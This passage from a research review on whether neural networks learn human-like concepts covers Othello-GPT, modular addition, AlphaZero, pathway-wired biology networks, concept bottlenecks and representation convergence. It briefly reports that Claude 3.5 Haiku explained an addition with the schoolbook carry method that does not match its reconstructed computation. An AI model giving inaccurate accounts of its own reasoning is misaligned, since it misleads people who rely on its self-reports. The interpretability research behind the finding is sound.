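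Other researchers have tried to identify the rules inside the network. According to Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, Lin and colleagues (2024) found a neuron that fires after a disc-trapping move and updates the network's representation of the board. Cao and colleagues also describe *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), which fits a decision tree to each neuron and converts the tree into a logical formula about the squares. This method resembles concept induction, with the advantage that the board provides exact labels for every input. Neurons that check the trapping condition were concentrated in layers 5 and 6.

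Cao and colleagues measured how well the model follows the rules when it chooses moves at random according to its own probabilities. The total probability of an illegal move grew during the game and reached 7.1% at move 58. The 0.01% reported by Li and colleagues doesn't conflict with this, because it counts only the most probable move, but it suggests that the model has learned the rules much more completely.

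The training data matter even more. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) found that models trained on random games recover more of Othello's structure than models trained on real ones. According to Cao and colleagues' summary, the model trained on championship games may accept a next move after one sequence of moves but reject it after another that leads to the same board. Most of its games also become invalid if someone replaces even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. Yet Li and colleagues' non-linear probes correctly identified the state of 90.6% of squares in this model, so a model can represent the board fairly accurately even when its behaviour doesn't depend consistently on the board.

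*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) treats such cases as evidence of a world model that explains only part of a network's behaviour. An intervention can therefore confirm the role of an ontology's concept on most inputs but reveal little about the inputs that the network processes differently.

### Modular addition by angles

In modular addition, numbers wrap round as they do on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. A person would normally add 10 and 3, notice that 13 is too large, and subtract 12. An ontology might therefore include concepts for the full sum, 13, and for whether it has passed 12.

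Nanda and colleagues, in a different study from 2023, reverse-engineered a small network trained on this task and found neither step. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the method the Clock. On a dial with 12 numbers, each number corresponds to an angle of 30 degrees times its value, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. For 10 + 3, the calculation goes as follows:

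1. The number 10 becomes 300°, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.866. The number 3 becomes 90°, with cosine 0 and sine 1.
2. The network combines them with the formulas for the sum of two angles. The new cosine is 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866, and the new sine is −0.866 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.
3. It scores every possible answer c by 0.866 × cos(30°c) + 0.5 × sin(30°c). The score is 1 for c = 1, 0.866 for c = 2 and −1 for c = 7, so the answer is 1.

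The full sum never appears, because it would correspond to 390°, which has the same cosine and sine as 30°. The number therefore wraps round without any subtraction. Zhong and colleagues trained their own networks on addition modulo 59. On a single circle of 59 numbers, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.994. Because this gap is so small, the networks use several circles, each with the numbers in a different order, and add up the scores.

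Zhong and colleagues compared two networks with a single layer each. Model B had ordinary attention, while model A had constant attention, which cannot multiply its inputs as step 2 requires. Model A learned the task anyway, by a method they call the Pizza, which averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. For 10 and 3, the average is (0.25, 0.067), in the direction of 15°. For 5 and 8, which also add up to 1, it is (−0.683, −0.183), in the direction of 195°. These directions are opposite, so both averages lie on one line through the centre. For any given sum, the averages of all pairs lie on one such line, so the network only has to identify the line.

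This method has a characteristic weakness. The points for 10 and 4 lie opposite each other, so their average is the centre of the circle, and so is the average for 9 and 3. The sums are 2 and 0, but the network cannot distinguish them with this circle. In general, the score for an answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)),

where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers. The Clock has only the second factor. For the right answer, that factor is 1, so the Pizza's score depends on how far apart a and b are, while the Clock's doesn't.

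To tell the networks apart, Zhong and colleagues measured how much the scores of right answers varied among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to their variation overall. This ratio was 0.17 for model A and 0.85 for model B, as expected if only model A's scores depend mainly on a − b. When they isolated single circles in model A, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%.

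In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that these are two algorithms. They examined the inputs to the first layer of neurons in the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. These inputs should form a circle if model B added angles before this point, but in both networks they filled a disc, as expected from the Pizza. They conclude that both designs implement the same algorithm and that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

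*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also found one method in both networks, at a more abstract level. It compares the method to using the Chinese remainder theorem to identify a number from its remainders. For example, a number below 12 that leaves 1 when divided by 3 and leaves 3 when divided by 4 must be 7. The networks can only approximate this because 59 is prime. In one group, a neuron that responds strongly to a number also responds strongly to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it. Other groups have other spacings, and only the right answer fits all of them.

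These studies describe the networks at different levels, so they can agree on an abstract algorithm even if the outputs of models A and B depend differently on a − b. Still, modular addition is a weaker example of one task with two algorithms than it was in 2023. The 50 traffic-signal networks are separate evidence that networks with the same task can rely on different concepts. The ordinary definition of addition modulo 59 holds for any network that answers correctly, whether it uses angles, averages or remainders, so an ontology that contains only this definition is true of the outputs but doesn't identify the computation.

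### Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic, does ordinary addition. The model had learned arithmetic during its general training. The researchers built a more readable substitute for parts of the model and traced which of the substitute's features influenced an answer.

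"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes two parallel paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. One path combines the approximate sizes of the numbers into a rough total of about 92. The other responds to a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, and indicates a total ending in 5. Together they determine the answer, because if the rough total is right to within 4, the sum lies between 88 and 96, and 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

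When asked how it had reached 95, the model output the schoolbook method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations but had to learn to do arithmetic by whatever method worked. The explanation is plausible and its arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't match the computation they reconstructed.

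An ontology of schoolbook addition would fail here, although some of its concepts match. The network does work with last digits, but the reconstructed paths do not pass a carry from the ones to the tens, because the rough total makes that step unnecessary. A probe might well decode a carry anyway, since it can be calculated from the two last digits, so probing might not reveal the failure. The interchange criterion would test directly whether the network uses a carry. If we replace the carry in 36 + 59 with the carry from a sum that has none, the schoolbook method predicts that the answer will change from 95 to 85. If the reconstruction is right, the network has no separate carry variable to replace.

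The reconstruction can be wrong because it describes the substitute and because people named the substitute's features. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, argue that such substitutes introduce abstractions that readers can mistake for the model's own. This is a fair warning about labels such as "rough total", but it is less of a concern for addition than for most topics, because Lindsey and colleagues could plot a feature's activity over all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. In these plots, a feature for last digits appears as a regular grid and a feature for rough size appears as a broad band, regardless of their labels.

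### Chess concepts without names

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, given the rules but no human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues trained linear probes for many human concepts, including material, king safety and threats of checkmate, in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022). They took many of these concepts from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine with human-written evaluation rules. They probed each layer at many points during training and found that the network's activations came to encode many of the concepts.

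This supports human ontologies more strongly than the train experiments do, because neither the training data nor the labels came from people. It suggests that some concepts are useful enough for people and networks to develop them independently. But we only know that the concepts can be decoded from the network, and a program that plays better than any person presumably also uses something that isn't on the list.

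In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for this additional knowledge. They chose positions in which AlphaZero's search selected one line of play over a clearly worse one. For each position, they used as few activations as possible to calculate a direction along which the selected line scored higher than the rejected one throughout. Each direction is a candidate concept that nobody has to name in advance.

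They then applied two filters. To test whether a candidate concept was teachable, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that strongly expressed it, and checked whether that version chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. To test whether the concept was new, they compared the activations produced by AlphaZero's games with those produced by human games, and kept the candidates they could reconstruct better from the first set.

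In the final experiment, four leading grandmasters first solved positions without help, then studied positions alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better in the last stage than in the first, although some improved much more than others. They learned from examples alone, without being given a name or definition for any concept.

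The experiment is encouraging but small. It had no comparison group that practised on other puzzles, so part of the improvement could reflect practice or a greater readiness to consider unusual moves. The filter for "new" concepts only compares activations, so it can't rule out that some strong player already had the idea. Finding the right moves also doesn't show that a grandmaster has acquired the same concept as the network. By Freiesleben's definition, people must also be able to communicate a human concept effectively, and the experiment didn't test whether the grandmasters could pass on what they had learned. The result does show that a concept missing from an ontology need not remain inaccessible to people, which matters for the argument that we need new words for what networks learn.

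### From small networks to large ones

Researchers can check small networks in ways that are impossible for large ones. A network that adds modulo 59 has only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs, so researchers can compare a proposed algorithm with all the network's outputs. In Othello, a short program can calculate the true board after any sequence of moves, and researchers can compare that board with the network's activations. A language model has too many possible inputs to check them all, and for most of the topics it handles, there is no agreed description of the true state to compare with its activations.

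The Othello result holds beyond one small design. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They report that the models learned the board layout with up to 99% accuracy, and that different models had very similar board features. But these models, too, were trained on Othello moves, so the experiment does not show that ordinary training on text produces equally orderly representations of other subjects.

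The evidence for such representations is uneven. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) used linear probes to predict places' coordinates from the activations of Llama-2. Garg compared their results with predictions based only on the spelling of the places' names. For places around the world, spelling explained 61% of the variance in the coordinates, and probes on the largest model explained 91%. Within New York City, spelling explained 33% and the probes 36%, so the probes gave no clear evidence of a city map. The same model can thus appear to match a human description at one scale but not another.

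A large model's accurate answers also don't show that it has a coherent picture of the problem. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* tested several language models on logic puzzles about seating arrangements. GPT-4, now an old model, solved all the fully specified puzzles. But a model with a coherent picture should also allow the same continuations after any two sets of statements that leave the same arrangements possible. GPT-4 scored only 0.21 out of 1 on this test. The Othello model trained on championship games has the same kind of inconsistency.

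Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave them satisfying insight into Claude 3.5 Haiku for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they describe in detail are therefore a selection of those in which the method worked, and other computations may be less tidy. We can use the reconstructed networks to establish that a kind of failure occurs and to design tests for it in larger models, but not to estimate how often it occurs in those models.

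### Ways an ontology can fail

The cases above show five kinds of failure, which call for different remedies:

- The ontology uses the wrong variables. In Othello, linear probes failed for "black" and "white" but succeeded for "mine" and "yours". One can repair this by defining new concepts from the old ones, provided somebody thinks of the right definition.
- The ontology defines the task but not the method. The definition of modular addition is true of every network that gives the right answers. Choosing between methods requires evidence from inside the network, or from patterns in its scores that the definition doesn't mention.
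- The ontology has some of the right concepts but the wrong steps. Schoolbook addition shares last digits with the computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it passes a carry where the network combines a last digit with a rough total. Adding more concepts would not help, because the relations between them have to change.
- The ontology lacks a concept. Schut and colleagues found directions in AlphaZero that lists of human chess concepts would not have suggested. People may be able to learn such a concept from examples, even before anyone can define it.
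- The ontology describes only one of several routes to the answer. Othello-GPT uses its board, but late in the game it often finds the legal moves before the board is complete. To detect this, one has to look separately at the inputs on which a shortcut would work, since an average over all inputs can hide it.

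## Networks built around an ontology

The studies described so far began with a trained network and looked for an ontology inside it. Some researchers instead build the ontology in before training. They use its relations to decide which neurons may be connected, or they make the network predict named concepts before its final answer. If either design worked as intended, the network would match the ontology by construction, and researchers would not need to search for a match.

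### Wiring after a biological ontology

Most of these networks come from biology, because biologists already have large hierarchies of processes, such as the Gene Ontology. *Using deep learning to model the hierarchical structure and function* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2018) introduced DCell, which predicts how well a yeast cell grows when some of its genes are missing. DCell has a separate group of neurons for each of 2,526 subsystems of the cell. According to Ideker Lab, which built DCell, each group takes input only from its subsystem's children in the hierarchy and sends output only to its parents. The lab trained DCell on about 12 million measurements of yeast, most from cells with two genes deleted.

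*Strategies to include prior knowledge in omics analysis with deep neural networks* states the wiring rule for these networks. If term i is a child of term j, training may adjust the weight W_ji between their nodes. Otherwise the weight stays at 0. Suppose "DNA repair" has genes A and B as its children, and "cell cycle" has B and C. The DNA repair node might compute f(0.8a_A + 0.3a_B), where a_A and a_B are the values for the two genes and f is a fixed function. The node cannot respond to gene C.

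P-NET applies the same idea to prostate cancer, with one node for each gene or pathway. A pathway is a set of genes whose products work together. In *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery*, Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues (2021) connected 3,007 pathways in layers, from specific processes to general ones. They used mutations and changes in the number of copies of each gene to train P-NET to distinguish 680 primary tumours from 333 advanced ones that resisted hormone treatment. P-NET reached an AUC of 0.93, which means it would score a randomly chosen advanced tumour higher than a randomly chosen primary one 93% of the time.

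Elmarakeby and colleagues then used an attribution method, DeepLIFT, to calculate how much each node contributed to the predictions. They took a high score as a sign that the gene or process the node is named after matters in advanced cancer. In the gene layer, several known drivers of prostate cancer scored highly, as did less expected genes such as MDM4. In the laboratory, disabling MDM4 slowed the growth of prostate cancer cells.

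That experiment supports the gene ranking, but it doesn't test whether the pathway nodes are named accurately. A gene node in P-NET receives data only about the gene it is named after, so its name is accurate. A pathway node receives data about many genes and can combine them in any proportion. If training sets the weight of gene A to zero, the "DNA repair" node in the example above passes on only the data about gene B, which also belongs to the cell cycle. The wiring limits what a node can respond to, but it doesn't ensure that the node measures the activity of the process it is named after.

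### The same network with random pathways

If the ontology helps because it is true, a network wired after a false one should do worse. The news release *How a yeast cell helps crack open the 'black box'* (2018) describes such a comparison for DCell. Ribosomes build a cell's proteins, and apoptosis is a process by which cells kill themselves. When the researchers wired ribosomes to apoptosis, DCell could no longer predict growth. The release gives no scores, and misplacing one vital component is a narrower test than scrambling the whole hierarchy.

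Elmarakeby and colleagues compared P-NET with a dense network that had the same number of parameters. P-NET did better on average, and the difference was significant for training sets of up to 500 tumours. But P-NET's connections follow real pathways, and each of its neurons also has fewer connections than in a dense network. Having few connections may help by itself when there are thousands of genes and only hundreds of patients. Separating the two effects requires a comparison with a network that has the same number of connections, placed at random.

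Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, did this for 15 published models. They ran each model 20 times with its real pathways and 20 times with random ones, on different divisions of the data into training and test sets. These are six of the results, as means and standard deviations:

| Model | Prediction | Measure | Real pathways | Random pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
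| P-NET | Primary or advanced prostate cancer | AUC | 0.899 ± 0.021 | 0.892 ± 0.027 |
| BINN | Disease type, from proteins | Accuracy | 0.944 ± 0.023 | 0.937 ± 0.017 |
| PINNet | Alzheimer's disease | AUC | 0.974 ± 0.062 | 0.974 ± 0.064 |
| PASNet | Long or short survival | AUC | 0.600 ± 0.067 | 0.608 ± 0.065 |
| DeepKEGG | Return of a cancer | AUC | 0.892 ± 0.088 | 0.897 ± 0.090 |
| pathDNN | Sensitivity to drugs | R² | 0.801 ± 0.007 | 0.806 ± 0.007 |

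For P-NET and BINN, the last column is for networks with random links both from genes to pathways and between pathways. When Caranzano and colleagues randomised only the links from genes in BINN, its accuracy was 0.958, higher than with real pathways. None of the 15 models did significantly better with real pathways, and DeepKEGG, pathDNN and MPVNN did significantly worse. To rule out a lucky random wiring, the researchers tried 30 other random wirings for five of the models and got similar results.

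P-NET's scores varied by more than 0.02 between runs, so a real advantage of about 0.01 could fail to reach significance in 20 runs. PASNet was only slightly better than guessing with either wiring, so we can learn little about pathways from its result. Still, real pathways had no clear advantage in 15 comparisons, which makes it unlikely that biological knowledge accounts for much of these models' accuracy. BINN and DeepKEGG even did significantly better with more or fewer connections than the real pathways have.

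Caranzano and colleagues suggest that databases leave out important genes and describe pathways as fixed, although pathways change with the state of the cell. *Informed, but Not Always Improved* (2025) studied graph networks, which pass information along known relations. It found that heavily perturbing these relations had little effect on results, but concluded that background knowledge could help considerably if the architecture suited it.

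One study, *From Latent to Blatant Space* (Lieftinck, 2025), did find an advantage for the real ontology. Lieftinck used the Gene Ontology to wire an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The data were the activity levels of 1,000 genes in 9,797 tumour samples from 32 types of cancer. In the control, he shuffled the links but kept the number at each node. The real wiring gave more accurate reconstructions whether he used it for compression, reconstruction or both. However, the compressed data separated the cancer types no better than with shuffled links.

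The task may explain the difference. A network that reconstructs 1,000 activity levels from a short summary needs to exploit which genes vary together, and the Gene Ontology groups many such genes. Classifying a tumour may require only a few informative genes, which a network can combine through almost any wiring. DCell's task may be closer to reconstruction, because the effect of deleting two genes can depend on how they work together.

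### Reading the nodes

A node's importance score also depends on the network's random starting weights, which have nothing to do with biology. Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, retrained P-NET 50 times, changing only these weights. The networks predicted about equally well, but many nodes had different importance scores from the published ones. In layers 5 and 6, the node originally ranked first came second. In another model, DTox, the correlation between the scores from two training runs ranged from −0.98 to 0.98. Several inputs often carry the same information, as the top and bottom traffic signals do, so different runs can rely on different inputs.

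Averaging over many runs reduces this problem but doesn't remove the influence of the wiring. Esser-Skala and Fortelny shuffled the tumours' labels so that P-NET had nothing real to learn. Its predictions on new tumours were no better than guessing, yet its nodes still received consistent importance scores. These scores had a correlation of 0.48 with the scores from the real labels. Nodes that could receive information from more of the network tended to score higher.

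They therefore compared each node's score with its score under shuffled labels. After this correction, the gene for the androgen receptor, a well-known driver of prostate cancer, stood out even more clearly. MDM4 still scored higher than it did under shuffled labels, but TP53, another well-known cancer gene, scored lower. TP53 may still be relevant, but its high score isn't evidence of that, because the network's wiring alone would have produced it.

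The correction also made the scores for different cancers less alike when they trained P-NET on lung, breast, colorectal and prostate cancer separately. Before the correction, the scores for any two cancers had a correlation of between 0.55 and 0.83, so a list of important processes in breast cancer would have looked much like the list for lung cancer. After it, the correlations were between −0.02 and 0.47.

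Good predictions are no evidence that a network's nodes represent the processes they are named after, although the usual interpretation assumes that this is why the network predicts well. In the randomly wired version, the node called "cell cycle" receives an arbitrary set of genes, so its name is false, but the network predicts just as well. *The illusion of interpretability in biologically informed neural networks*, a 2026 preprint, goes further and rejects the assumption that the weights and activations of pathway nodes reflect biological mechanisms.

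Even the sign of an activation can be arbitrary. A node with the value 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 2 contributes 1 to the next layer, and so does a node with the value −0.5 and a weight of −2. Lieftinck found that nodes for the same process often had opposite signs in different training runs, so a negative activation did not mean that the process was less active.

But equal accuracy doesn't show that the names in the original network are wrong, because the two versions may work differently inside. To test the names, one has to examine the nodes themselves. Lieftinck checked whether each node's activation picked out cancers in which the process it was named after was known to be unusual. The node for cholesterol metabolism, for instance, distinguished cancers of the liver and adrenal glands, where cholesterol metabolism is especially active. This is encouraging, but a plain average of the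 cholesterol genes might do as well. If so, the name describes the node's inputs, and training added little.

Rankings of genes don't depend on the names of pathways. Caranzano and colleagues checked DeepKEGG's 100 most important features against a database and found 21 linked to tumours when the pathways were real and 20 when they were random. In *Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance*, Miller, Roman and colleagues (2025) tested P-NET on data in which they had altered one gene. Whenever P-NET predicted better than chance, it ranked that gene first. A researcher who wants a list of genes to test in the laboratory can therefore still use such a network, but may not need an ontology to build it.

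### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A pathway node only has to obey the wiring. In a concept bottleneck model, people also supply labels for the intermediate concepts, and the network must predict these before it predicts anything else. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, use a simple version. Given activations a from an existing network, the model computes

ĉ = Qa and ŷ = σ(w · ĉ + b),

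where ĉ is a list of concept scores, ŷ is the predicted probability of the label, Q, w and b are learned, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training reduces the error in the label and λ times the error in the concepts, so a larger λ makes the model follow people's concepts more closely.

The label depends only on the concept scores ĉ, so the network uses the concepts by construction, and a person can read the weights w as an explanation. A person can also correct a wrong score and see how the prediction changes. But a score can take many values, so it can carry more information than the yes or no that people have in mind, which researchers call leakage.

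Suppose the harbour office wants to predict which boats will sail within the hour. The only concepts are "fishing boat" and "ferry", and what really matters is whether smoke is coming from the funnel. A trained model might produce these scores:

| Photograph | Fishing boat | Ferry | Sum | Sails within the hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing boat with smoke | 0.95 | 0.10 | 1.05 | Yes |
| Fishing boat without smoke | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 | No |
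| Ferry with smoke | 0.10 | 0.95 | 1.05 | Yes |
| Ferry without smoke | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 | No |

The scores for "fishing boat" and "ferry" are all correct when rounded, and the rule "the sum is above 1" predicts every departure. But the type of boat has nothing to do with when it sails. The model encodes the smoke in the second decimal place of the scores, so an explanation based on these scores would be that being a fishing boat and being a ferry both make a boat more likely to leave. If a clerk corrected the scores to exactly 1 and 0, the sum would always be 1 and could no longer predict departures.

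*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei et al., 2021) demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits. The two concepts were whether a digit is a 4 and whether it is a 5. Their scores helped predict whether *other* digits were odd or even. For those digits, the correct answer to both questions is always no, so the concepts contain no information about whether the digit is odd or even.

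*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu et al., 2021) used attribution methods to trace concept scores back to the input and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. A score can therefore be correct for the wrong reason, just as a probe can detect a dog from the lawn around it. Attribution maps are hard to interpret, so the digit experiment is stronger evidence.

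Rounding the scores before the model predicts the label removes the leak in the harbour example and reduces accuracy to 50%, the most that the two concepts can support. Rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty, because a half-hidden boat with a score of 0.55 becomes a definite fishing boat. And a model that learns many concepts together with the label can still encode extra information by getting some of them wrong.

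Another option is to train the concept scores first, without the label, and then keep them fixed. Training then doesn't reward the model for encoding the smoke, but the scores may still contain traces of it, and they can't adapt to the task. Mahinpei and colleagues found that natural precautions like this did not fully prevent leakage.

Designers can also add a route that lets the unlisted information bypass the concepts. Parisini and colleagues note that this lets the model express more but makes it less interpretable, since nobody knows what information the extra route carries. The cleanest solution is to add "smoke from the funnel" to the list of concepts, but someone must first notice that it is missing.

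### Concept frustration

Parisini and colleagues propose a way to notice that a concept is missing. Someone who believes the Earth is flat might describe every position by its distance from the North Pole and its distance from the South Pole. On the surface, moving towards one pole means moving away from the other. A diver who descends into the ocean gets closer to both at once, which makes no sense to someone without a concept of depth. Parisini and colleagues call a hidden concept, such as depth, "frustrating" if its relations to the known concepts conflict with how those concepts relate to each other.

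The test compares three directions in the activations. Two come from the concept bottleneck model and represent listed concepts. The third comes from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, without any concept labels. Let Z be the similarity between the two listed concepts, and let S₁ and S₂ be their similarities to the unlabelled feature, all between −1 and 1. The three are frustrated if

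sign(Z) ≠ sign(S₁ × S₂).

For example, if Z is −0.6, S₁ is −0.5 and S₂ is −0.4, the product S₁ × S₂ is 0.2. The feature is opposed to both concepts, so we would expect the concepts to be similar, but they are also opposed to each other. The pair's frustration is the largest absolute value of S₁ × S₂ among all the features that conflict with the pair.

Ordinary angles are a poor measure of similarity here because much of what the activations contain has no bearing on the task. Parisini and colleagues therefore train another small network to predict the label directly from the activations. At each input on which it is nearly undecided, they calculate g, the direction in which its output rises fastest. They then define the similarity of two directions u and v as

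uᵀFv / √(uᵀFu × vᵀFv),

where F is an average of p(1 − p)ggᵀ over these inputs and p is the predicted probability. Differences between u and v that don't affect the prediction then count for nothing. This also introduces a dependence on the small network. If g were the same for every input, all similarities would be 1 or −1 and no three directions could be frustrated, so the test only works if the network is non-linear near its decision boundary.

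In 50 simulations of each geometry, this measure was significantly higher for a round Earth than for a flat one (p = 0.005), while the version with ordinary angles did not differ significantly between them (p = 0.12). Parisini and colleagues also generated 600 artificial datasets, in which frustration made concept bottleneck models' predictions and concept scores less accurate. The unrestricted network did about equally well whether the hidden concepts conflicted with the known ones or reinforced them, so frustration had not simply made the task harder.

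For this artificial data, they derived the best accuracy that a model can achieve from the listed concepts alone:

accuracy = ½ + (1/π) × arctan √(P/R).

P is the part of the variance in the quantity behind the label that the listed concepts can predict, and R is the rest. The accuracy is 75% if P equals R and about 83% if P is three times R. A hidden concept that tends to counteract the listed ones reduces P, even though the listed concepts and their effects on the label stay the same.

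They then tried two real tasks. The first was detecting sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines. The listed concepts were positive and negative sentiment, and the unlisted one was the intensity of the sentiment. Positive and negative sentiment were inversely correlated, but intensity rose with both. The second task was telling gulls from terns in photographs. The listed concepts were white upperparts and a gull-like shape, and the unlisted one was a solid wing pattern. In both tasks, adding the unlisted concept to the model reduced the frustration between the two listed ones. The features in the dictionary stayed the same, so the change must have come from how the model represented the original concepts.

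The evidence from these tasks is weak because the result was barely significant in each (p = 0.0488) and came from ten training runs that shared much of their data. Parisini and colleagues call frustration a "contradiction", which is too strong a word. Three quantities can all be negatively correlated with one another without violating any axiom, as the two distances and depth are in their example. They only violate the expectation that two things opposed to a third will resemble each other. Frustration may therefore mean that an ontology lacks a useful concept, but it doesn't prove that the ontology's axioms are wrong.

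Parisini and colleagues also knew which concept was missing, because they had left it out. Someone applying the test to a new problem would get an unnamed feature from the autoencoder's dictionary and would have to find out what it represents before adding it to the ontology.

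## Arguments on whether learned concepts should resemble human ones

An unnamed feature in an autoencoder's dictionary may be a familiar concept that was left out of the ontology, or one that people have never used. Which is more likely depends on why networks and people form the concepts they do. Some researchers argue that certain concepts fit the structure of the world so well that any good learner will find them. Others expect networks to rely more and more on distinctions that people have no words for.

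### Natural abstractions

In 2021 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis. He observed that most physical systems affect distant things only through a small summary. For example, the steam in a ship's boiler contains an enormous number of molecules, but the gauge on the bridge responds only to their pressure. He hypothesized that many kinds of learner will find approximately the same summaries, and that people use these summaries as concepts in everyday thought and language.

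Wentworth and David Lorell (2023) later gave a mathematical argument for why learners should agree. Let X₁ and X₂ be two long series of tosses of the same bent coin. The coin's bias has two special properties:

- Mediation: anyone who knows the bias learns nothing more about X₂ from seeing X₁.
- Redundancy: either series alone is long enough to determine the bias.

Suppose that a person's variable Λ has the mediation property and a network's variable M has the redundancy property, so that M = g₁(X₁) = g₂(X₂) for some functions g₁ and g₂. Given Λ, the two series are independent, so g₁(X₁) and g₂(X₂) are too. But both are equal to M, so M is independent of itself given Λ, which is possible only if M doesn't vary once Λ is fixed. Λ therefore determines M. If both variables have both properties, each determines the other, and the person and the network have the same concept, though they may label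 its values differently.

The proof assumes that both learners assign the same probabilities to what they observe. A network whose variables have the mediation property must contain enough information to determine the bias, but it needn't store the bias separately or use it as one quantity. The argument therefore supports decodability much more than it supports structural match.

Many human concepts may also lack the redundancy property. For example, whether *Marta* is a working boat could depend on its licence, which nobody can determine by looking at the hull. Pafla and colleagues argue that even a hammer counts as a hammer because of what people with hands can do with it. There is less reason to expect a network that has never held a hammer to draw the boundary in the same place, except that people talk and write about hammers.

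The evidence from trained networks is mixed. AlphaZero's activations came to encode many human chess concepts without any human games, as the hypothesis predicts. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026), which is mostly about the opposite possibility, cites the Principal Odor Map as another example. This learned arrangement of molecules by smell also predicts how the receptors, nerves and behaviour of distantly related animals respond. However, the networks that learned modular addition had no variable for the full sum. People calculate that sum because of how they write numbers, but the task doesn't require it. The hypothesis seems more plausible for kinds of things than for methods of working something out.

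### What different models agree on

Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a related claim about models alone. They argued that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one model learns from images and another from text. They reasoned that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, that larger models are more likely to find them, and that training favours simple solutions.

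To test this, researchers need to compare vectors from models that share no coordinates. They run photographs through an image model and the matching captions through a language model. For each of the n pairs, they list its k nearest neighbours in each model. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average share of neighbours that appear in both lists:

mKNN = (1/n) × Σ |N_image(i) ∩ N_text(i)| / k.

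If a photograph of a ferry and its caption share two of their ten neighbours, that pair scores 0.2. Other measures compare all the similarities between items at once. The best known is centred kernel alignment (CKA).

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can score higher on similarity measures such as CKA for reasons unrelated to shared concepts. When each of n items is represented by a vector of d numbers, the CKA score between unrelated representations grows with d/n, so wider models look more alike. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so their highest score tends to be higher by chance.

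Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that any remaining similarity was due to chance. They recalculated the highest score over all layers for each shuffle and set a threshold τ that these scores rarely exceeded. A raw score s then becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. For example, a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.35 becomes 0.05/0.65, or about 0.08.

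Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language models, using 1,024 images with text. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 before the correction to 0.45 after it. For Procrustes distance, which measures how well one set of points can be rotated onto another, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For mKNN, which measures how many nearest neighbours two models share, it stayed near 0.85. More capable language models therefore matched the image models more closely on which items were neighbours, but the trend was much weaker for how far apart the items were. The researchers describe this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, which they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

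Agreement between models can correlate strongly with capability and still be low. Huh and colleagues reported mKNN scores between image and language models that reached only about 0.16, and they left open whether this counted as strong or weak agreement. At that score, two models' lists of ten nearest neighbours share 1.6 items on average. Chance would give a score of k/(n − 1), or about 0.1 shared neighbours for 1,024 items, so the agreement is real, but most of the neighbours differ.

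*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes that only local relations converge. The paper notes that mKNN ignores distances while CKA depends on numerical similarities, so the two measures differ in more than whether they are local or global. For a global measure that also ignores distances, it uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. The score is the share of the n − 1 links in each model's tree that also appear in the other's. After the same correction, this score also generally rose with capability.

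The tree largely reflects local structure. If all distances differ, it contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these make up at least half of its links. Models that give items the same nearest neighbours will therefore have much of the tree in common. Shared links between distant groups would be better evidence that the models are similar on a larger scale.

You and colleagues then counted a shared link for less when its length differed between the models, using the weight

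exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / τ),

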